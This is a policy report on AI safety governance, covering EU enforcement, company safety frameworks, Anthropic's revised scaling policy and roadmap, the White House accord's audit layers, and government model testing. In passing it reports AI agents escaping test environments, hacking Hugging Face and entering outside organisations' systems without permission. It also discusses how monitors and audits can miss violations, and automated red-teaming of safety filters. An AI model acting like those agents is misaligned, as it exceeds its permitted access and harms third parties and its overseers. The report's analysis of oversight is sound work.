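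OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

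Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, whereas some of the most dangerous behaviour may occur in a laboratory before release. Detection is also weak. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, or about one for each company that received questions. The Commission's only known enforcement so far has been to request information, so it is too early to tell whether the code and the fines behind it have made any model safer.

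### Slow standards or quick codes

A harmonised standard can affect companies and citizens in 27 countries for years, which is a good reason to consult widely before giving it legal force. Consultation on the AI standards has been less open than that. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominated the work. It asked which organisations the experts belonged to, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing this. The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in November 2026, but two days later she announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

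Another argument for formal standards is that they can be aligned internationally, and companies that sell worldwide would rather follow one set of rules. But in 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, because of what ETUC (2024) calls "the specificities of the European context". The concern was serious, because general risk standards help an organisation manage risks to its own goals, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The European drafts should therefore fit the law better, but companies may have to follow two sets of standards.

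A code can keep up with the technology more easily than a standard can. The first standard came out more than three years after the Commission's request, the same month the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, and ISO reviews its published standards only every five years. The code's drafters also had an easier job, because they were writing for a small number of developers, several of which already had safety frameworks to borrow from. This helps explain why the code was finished quickly, but it also means the code may partly record what developers were already doing. The EU was still right to start with a code for frontier models, because a standard begun at the same time would probably be unfinished.

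Some parts of the code could become standards sooner than others. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for managing risk. The two have much in common on organisation. Standards make top management responsible for risk and require a separate body to oversee it. Most of the companies name someone responsible and some have an oversight body, but few say whether these people will have enough staff and money. A standard could settle these points now, along with rules for recording decisions and reviewing the framework. The companies are ahead in other areas, as some have procedures for reporting serious incidents or letting outsiders stress-test a model, which general risk standards rarely cover.

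Capability thresholds are much less ready. In a risk standard, the size of a risk depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm, whereas a capability threshold covers only what the model can do. Suppose two models can give a beginner the same help with a biological weapon, but one is available to 1,000 vetted scientists and the other to anyone who downloads it. Both cross the same threshold, although the second is far more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often don't explain why they chose a threshold, or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity, and recommend that future standards require both explanations.

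Nobody yet has enough evidence to put reliable numbers on these risks, so a standard that fixed the thresholds today could give legal protection to a bad guess for years. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It could first request standards for responsibilities, record-keeping and incident reports, and leave the thresholds in the code of practice, where experts can revise them as the tests improve.

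## Safety deadlines that AI companies set themselves

In May 2024, when the EU did not yet have a code of practice, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before an international summit in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic went further in 2026 and published a roadmap of safety goals with dates. No government imposed these deadlines, so the companies' record of meeting them helps show how much a public promise can do by itself.

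### The promise in Seoul

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, which Britain and South Korea hosted. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government explained in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, unless it already had one. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023.

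*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) listed 12 published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Four more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 20. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted the same 12 frameworks in December 2025. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

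The deadline seems to have hurried companies that were willing to publish a framework, but to have had no effect on the others. If companies had been adopting frameworks at their own pace, a few more would probably have published their first during the rest of 2025, but none did. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the Seoul agreement set no penalty for this. Two major Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had never signed the agreement.

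### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a document that promised very little, and even the better frameworks had vague thresholds. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although METR counts both as having published frameworks.

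In December 2025, a more detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded the 12 frameworks against 65 practices, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% for a practice it did not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. It lost marks for phrases such as "may consider". The practices covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

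Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none had a process for finding kinds of risk they had not already listed. Seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audits.

Companies could score much higher by copying one another. Suppose one company scores 75% for appointing a risk officer and 0% for audits, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 37.5%, but a company that copied the better policy on each would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues did this calculation for all 65 practices and got 54%, three times the median. The gap between the combined score and the median was widest for governance, where appointing a risk officer or paying for an audit requires no new science.

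These scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could do well by writing a detailed framework and ignoring it, while a careful company with a short framework would do badly. The standard is also very demanding for such a young industry. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. The rankings also depend heavily on what the graders count. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which covers more safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

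The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, also looked beyond the frameworks. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several reviewers share the institute's worries about advanced AI, and four of the companies did not answer its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls.

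The grades are therefore debatable, but both studies found the same weaknesses. Thresholds were often too vague to measure, and few companies let anyone independent check their decisions. Vague thresholds are also easy to revise. xAI's draft framework did contain specific thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

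### From promise to law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

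Laws in California, New York and the EU now require a kind of document that AI companies invented, which is some of the best evidence that the companies' voluntary frameworks mattered. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the frameworks as a foundation for these laws. The laws also seem to have improved the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including xAI and Meta, had published or updated fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

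The fines are small, however. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, while the EU could fine the same company €15 million or more. Even if regulators caught every violation, a $1 million fine would not deter a company from a violation worth more than that to it.

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer can make its framework hard to break by writing "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause". Companies can also put their legal promises in one document and their ambitions in another. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, which left it freer to experiment with its main safety policy. The auditors in Illinois may be able to check whether a company follows its framework, but they will have little to check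 if the promises are vague.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's main safety policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy, on which many other companies modelled their frameworks. As late as version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic described it as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people understood this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of AI capability without equivalent safeguards.

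Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the language that implied a pause. For each capability threshold, the company now lists separately what it will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic promises to monitor all its internal AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and complete some ambitious security projects. It recommends that every developer also make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet this higher standard alone.

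The company's reason is the race described earlier, in which a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and never meant such policies to cause a pause. The old policy would probably have required protection against state-backed attackers within about two years. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic could have met that requirement only by pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

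Capability thresholds had also proved harder to use than expected. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a developer that paused amid such uncertainty would probably appear to be raising a false alarm.

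The old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed one, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, the ability to double the pace of AI progress.

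Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the new threshold with an example. If developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A company could double its researchers' productivity without reaching the threshold, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

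Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a model this capable, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If all its rivals at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves out the most likely situation, a close rival with weaker safeguards. In the two situations covered, Anthropic alone decides whether the evidence about its rivals is good enough.

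Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, whose reviewers want Anthropic to restore its promise. The index does not establish whether the other three companies were following Anthropic's example.

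If each company promises only to be no riskier than its rivals, then once one company cuts its safeguards, all the others can do the same without breaking their promises. Anthropic's old promise had an escape clause, but it still required the company to justify going ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic can choose to hold back, as it did in November when it delayed training its next model, but it no longer makes a general promise to do so.

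### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

To make up for the weaker promises, Anthropic began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models. The roadmap covers security, protection against misuse, alignment (whether the models themselves behave safely) and policy. Anthropic calls the entries public goals rather than hard commitments. The table combines the 19 October version of the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) with the company's archive of *Previous goals* (2026). Anthropic had not changed the roadmap again by 24 November.

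| Goal | First date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| First phase of research on isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
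| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Reported complete on 8 July |
| Prototype for tracing outputs to a specific model | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Completed |
| Check that training and behaviour follow Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Publication rule clarified in July | Retired 19 October, partly unmet |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October 2026 |
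| Policy proposal on evaluators inside companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October | Not yet due |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Monitor all internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added in October | Not yet due |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added in October | Not yet due |

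Automated red-teaming, or using software to search for ways around a model's safeguards, is the clearest success. Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find ways past the filters that block help with biological weapons. It gave its automated system eight of the same questions and tested each against three generations of filters, for 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks or months. In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could do this, so the target was not obviously easy. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison mentions only biological ones. Attackers who built a similar system might also find weaknesses much faster.

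The goal for Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, went less well. Anthropic said in February that its practices were already fairly close to this goal. It kept the constitution up to date and reported tests of its models' behaviour. But it did not challenge its own safety arguments as thoroughly as it had planned, and it stopped routinely checking training data, perhaps sensibly, after the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. It also removed the whole goal 18 days after it was due and did not replace it, so the roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment.

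Some goals are almost impossible to miss. After the data-retention report, Anthropic only had to publish a new goal or announce that it would not. It decided against a new goal, explaining that a major project on the subject was already under way. It can meet its January goal on the pace of AI development by publishing a proposal or explaining why it decided not to. The subject is still a notable addition, because in February the company wanted policy proposals that would not slow democracies relative to autocracies. By October it thought that governments might need to target the speed of development directly, because AI systems that automate research could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up.

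Anthropic thinks this automation could plausibly arrive as soon as early 2027 and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But its broadest security goal is not due until July 2027, and it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list. In terms of Mosca's rule, the safeguards could take longer to install than the dangerous ability takes to arrive. The roadmap does not require Anthropic to wait for the safeguards.

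### Can a company bind itself with a date?

Anthropic argues that public dates force its departments to work together. Karnofsky's main example is the earlier effort to stop people from using Claude to make biological and chemical weapons. Researchers developed new filters largely because of pressure from the old policy. Engineers then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other employees handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests triggered the filters, and partner companies that offered Claude had to install the same protection. These people had different managers and priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved such strong protection, although he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

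Karnofsky helped run this work, so he is not a neutral witness, but he identifies specific decisions that the policy changed. However, those decisions date from the old policy, when Anthropic had promised not to deploy a dangerous model without the safeguards. Now it only has to explain itself if it misses a roadmap goal. Karnofsky replies that the old policy worked through the fear of embarrassment and did not need to be unbreakable. He also found that its hardest requirements were so daunting and abstract that the earlier urgency disappeared.

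Mowshowitz expects the roadmap to have some influence on Anthropic, but objects that the company can rewrite it at any time. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic writes the goals, judges whether it has met them, and decides whether its own argument for releasing a model is strong enough. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself of such an argument if it wants to badly enough. Outsiders who rely on the policy therefore have to trust the company.

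The roadmap's first eight months partly support both men. In May, ten days before the first phase of the network research was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on more general security improvements. Publishing the date had not stopped other priorities from delaying the project. Anthropic then reported that it had broadly met the new date, but had spent most of its effort on prototypes and neglected physical security. A deadline can make people finish a project but still let them reduce its scope. When Anthropic dropped the data-retention goal, it said that other internal processes would apply enough pressure, so even the company does not think that every important project needs a public deadline.

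Still, Anthropic recorded and explained these changes, which DARPA did not do when it abandoned its goals for machine intelligence. Anthropic's employees can see the full roadmap and compare the public explanations with what they know. The company's risk reports must also discuss missed goals, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of those reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. Outsiders could check that more easily than they can judge whether a project was "broadly achieved".

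The two sides are partly describing different problems. Departments that all want better security but have other work face something close to a coordination problem, so a shared deadline can help them. But when Anthropic has to decide whether to hold back a profitable model while a rival releases one, it is in a race. A goal it can rewrite does little to restrain it then, because it will be most tempted to change the goal when the goal is hardest to keep. The roadmap is therefore better suited to getting safety work done than to deciding whether AI development should wait for that work.

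Like Williams and Freund, Anthropic hoped that other developers would publish dated goals too. If several did, outsiders could compare the goals and see which companies had chosen easy ones. So far there is little sign that they have. The Future of Life Institute's summary of progress at rival companies covers safety frameworks, testing and incident reports, but no dated roadmaps. This is weak evidence, because the summary does not mention Anthropic's roadmap either. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, which would leave little to set a date for. The big American developers now share a few dates under the White House accord of September 2026, including a 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors, but they agreed those dates with the government.

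## The White House accord and government testing of models

Anthropic can postpone or drop the goals in its safety roadmap because nobody outside the company helped set them. In September 2026, it and five other American companies made a set of safety promises to President Trump, and in December the companies agreed deadlines for those promises with a federal task force. The first deadline is 31 December 2026, so there are no results yet and only the accord's design can be judged. The government also runs a separate programme, mostly out of public view, to test powerful models before release.

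### Four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX owns. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general; Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

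The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
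2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether engineers fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's server. The first layer should raise an alarm. The internal team might stage a similar break-in to see whether the alarm goes off, and the auditor would repeat the exercise independently. If both found that the alarm often failed, the board committee could order managers to fix it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four real cases of its models entering outsiders' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

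American public companies control their accounts in much the same way, with internal checks, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Directors therefore already know the arrangement, even if they know little about AI.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

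### From promises to dates

The September text had no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director, Jay Clayton, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, from 2017 to 2020.

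The task force first acted after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October it was telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). American aviation gets honest reports partly by protecting the people who make them, and a threat without such protection could discourage companies from reporting.

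On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed with them on five dated commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column of the table below gives the minimum a company could do to meet each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | Least effort |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Rename an existing team |
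| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan with distant dates |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write down current practice |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Try to schedule a meeting |

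A company could meet all five deadlines without making any model safer. That is partly unavoidable at first, since a company must hire an auditor before it can be audited. But the order of the deadlines is awkward, because the auditor arrives up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The board's review is also due the same day as the standards, so the directors may be able to confirm only that the standards exist. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A deadline for the first audit report would be more informative than any of the existing five.

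The promised roadmaps could matter most. In late 2026 Anthropic was the only one of the six companies known to have published a detailed set of dated safety goals, and all six should have one by the new year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models out of systems they should not enter. This is narrower than Anthropic's roadmap, which also covers theft of the model and misuse by customers. But if the six plans cover the same controls in enough detail, outsiders could see which company has set the easiest deadlines.

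### What an audit would have to settle

An accounting firm checks a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write, and publishes its opinion. A regulator inspects the firm's work. The AI companies have agreed to hire auditors without settling who will write the rules, whether the auditors will publish their opinions, or who will inspect the auditors' work.

Even the auditor's job is unclear. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but in the December statement, the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors the models becomes one of the controls, so someone else has to assess whether that monitoring works.

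How useful an audit is will depend largely on what the auditor can access. An auditor who sees only written policies can confirm only that they exist. To find out whether the policies work, the auditor would have to run the models, including any that the company uses internally but has not released, and read the records of past alarms. Companies have a fair reason to resist, because each additional person with access increases the risk that a model or trade secret will leak. Letting auditors work only on the company's own premises and computers would reduce that risk.

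Then somebody has to decide what counts as passing. Suppose an auditor tests a monitoring system by planting *n* violations. If the system misses a share *m* of all violations, the chance that it catches every planted one is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

A system that misses 6% of violations would still get a perfect score on 50 tests about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score lets the auditor be fairly confident only that the system misses no more than about 6%. Reaching the same confidence that it misses no more than 1% takes a perfect score on about 300 tests. If models attempted 1,000 violations a year, as many as 60 could go unnoticed at a 6% miss rate, compared with at most 10 at 1%. Real violations may also be harder to spot than planted ones. The auditor cannot decide whether missing 60 is acceptable. Under the current schedule, that would presumably depend on the company's own minimum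 standards.

The audit reports go to the board committee, and none of the December commitments requires a company to publish them or give them to the government. Directors could receive a bad report, accept management's promise to improve and tell nobody. Rival companies would not learn the results either, so they could not match one another's restraint. Even a one-page public summary of each audit would help.

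There is no penalty for missing a deadline. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor. But a company that openly admitted missing the deadline would not have deceived anyone.

### Testing models before release

The testing programme began with a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. The programme focuses on models that are good at hacking. Developers can decline, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

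Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the order also gave federal agencies 30 or 60 days to make a series of improvements to their own cyber defences. Early access also serves this purpose, because if a new model can find holes in widely used software, defenders have up to a month to find and repair them before attackers can use it.

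An earlier draft would have given defenders 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who said that Trump had been due to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from industry. One objector was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. The change left defenders with a third of the time, but fewer developers would probably have joined a voluntary scheme with the longer wait. A developer that waits three months while a competitor releases immediately could lose many of its customers.

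Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August they went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release details, according to the technology news site The Information.

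The government had meanwhile shown that it could stop a model without authority from the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The newsletter *Nvidia backs $10B AI deal* (2026) identifies them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reports that the government made Anthropic block access for anyone who was not a US citizen. A company with customers worldwide can't easily check everyone's citizenship, which may be why Anthropic had to disable the models altogether. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

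This gives developers a strong reason to cooperate with the voluntary tests, but a weaker reason to install any particular safeguard. A penalty encourages a safeguard only if installing it makes the penalty less likely. Suppose losing a model for a few weeks costs a developer $1 billion. The chance of losing it is 30% without the safeguard and still 25% with it, because officials may act for unpublished reasons. The safeguard then reduces the expected loss by $50 million. If a public rule lowered the chance with the safeguard to 5%, the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $250 million, with no increase in the penalty.

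Developers also have reason to wonder whether safety is the government's only concern. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over loosening the company's safeguards on military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The testing programme, by contrast, is meant to find out whether safeguards are strong enough.

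### Whether a secret test can coordinate anyone

In the earlier example of a machine maker and a coatings maker, a published launch year raised each firm's expected gain from 0.6 to 3. If only the machine maker has seen the plan and follows it, the coatings maker still has to guess, so each firm's expected gain is 0.6, the same as with no plan.

The framework may work well among the companies at the August briefing. Each knows roughly what the government will look for and that its main rivals have heard the same, so they can prepare similar safeguards at the same time. Companies that weren't at the briefing can't coordinate this way. Semafor expected them to face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, since they would be agreeing to a test without knowing its terms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

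The auditors hired under the accord have the same problem unless officials brief them too. An auditor could approve a company's controls in January, and the government could then delay the company's next model over something the audit didn't cover. Insurers, customers and foreign governments can't rely on the framework either.

Officials could publish the rules for testing while keeping the questions secret, much as driving examiners publish the rules of the road but not the route of the test. There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. A developer that knows them can train its model to pass, and a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers. These reasons don't prevent officials from publishing which abilities they test for, how long a review takes, what sort of result leads them to ask for a delay, and how a company can dispute it. Publishing this could help companies coordinate,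 as the government's openly developed encryption standards already have. It would also let outsiders notice if officials later weakened the rules.

### What the accord can and can't enforce

The companies and the task force moved fast, agreeing dates 65 days after the signing, with the first deadlines 28 days after that. Europe's code of practice took most of a year to write, and its first harmonised AI standard took more than three years. The regular meetings can deal with other problems too. On 3 December the participants also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

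Meta and xAI both signed the accord, though Meta had refused to sign Europe's code and xAI had accepted only one chapter of it. They may have signed because the accord commits them to less, or because it is harder to refuse a president whose government buys their products and controls their exports. The six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed the European code, or any Chinese developer.

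Direct rivals can make these promises without penalties because the promises are cheap to keep. Suppose a company saves $20 million by not hiring an auditor, and there is an even chance that outsiders find out. Hiring one is worthwhile if getting caught would cost more than $40 million in embarrassment, lost customers and official displeasure, which is plausible for companies of this size. But if holding back a new model costs $1 billion, the same chance of detection requires a penalty above $2 billion. The four layers don't require a company to stop training or selling a model while engineers repair its controls, so the accord avoids this larger expense. The accord will probably lead companies to hire auditors, but it gives much less reason to expect them to obey an auditor who recommends a delay.

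Companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants the contract renewed a reason to be lenient. The first auditors will be checking standards that their clients wrote. The task force could reduce the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, but it would still need experts who can tell a demanding audit from an easy one. None of the four officials who lead the task force made a career in AI research, and the December schedule leaves the technical work to the companies and the people they hire.

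Still, independent checks were among the weakest parts of the companies' earlier safety frameworks, so the accord at least addresses a gap. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and a year of audits before then could show legislators what access auditors need and which standards are too vague to test. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

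Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel its members. They accept this because the law generally requires them to belong in order to deal with the public. An AI developer could simply leave a voluntary body after being fined. To keep its members, the body would need a similar law, or large customers, such as the federal government, that buy only from members.

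## Proposals to tie AI development to safety milestones

The White House accord has companies check their safety controls but does not require them to stop training while they fix a fault. Since 2024, AI companies, their employees and outside researchers have proposed rules that could require this, though none is law yet. Most of the proposals would bar a developer from taking certain steps until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

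### What the proposals would limit

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It soon had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the letter, much of which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. They wanted slowing down to be possible if it became necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

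In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces the next AI. He also argued that in 6–12 months a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

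*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces stronger AI systems. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Amodei still rejects a general pause.

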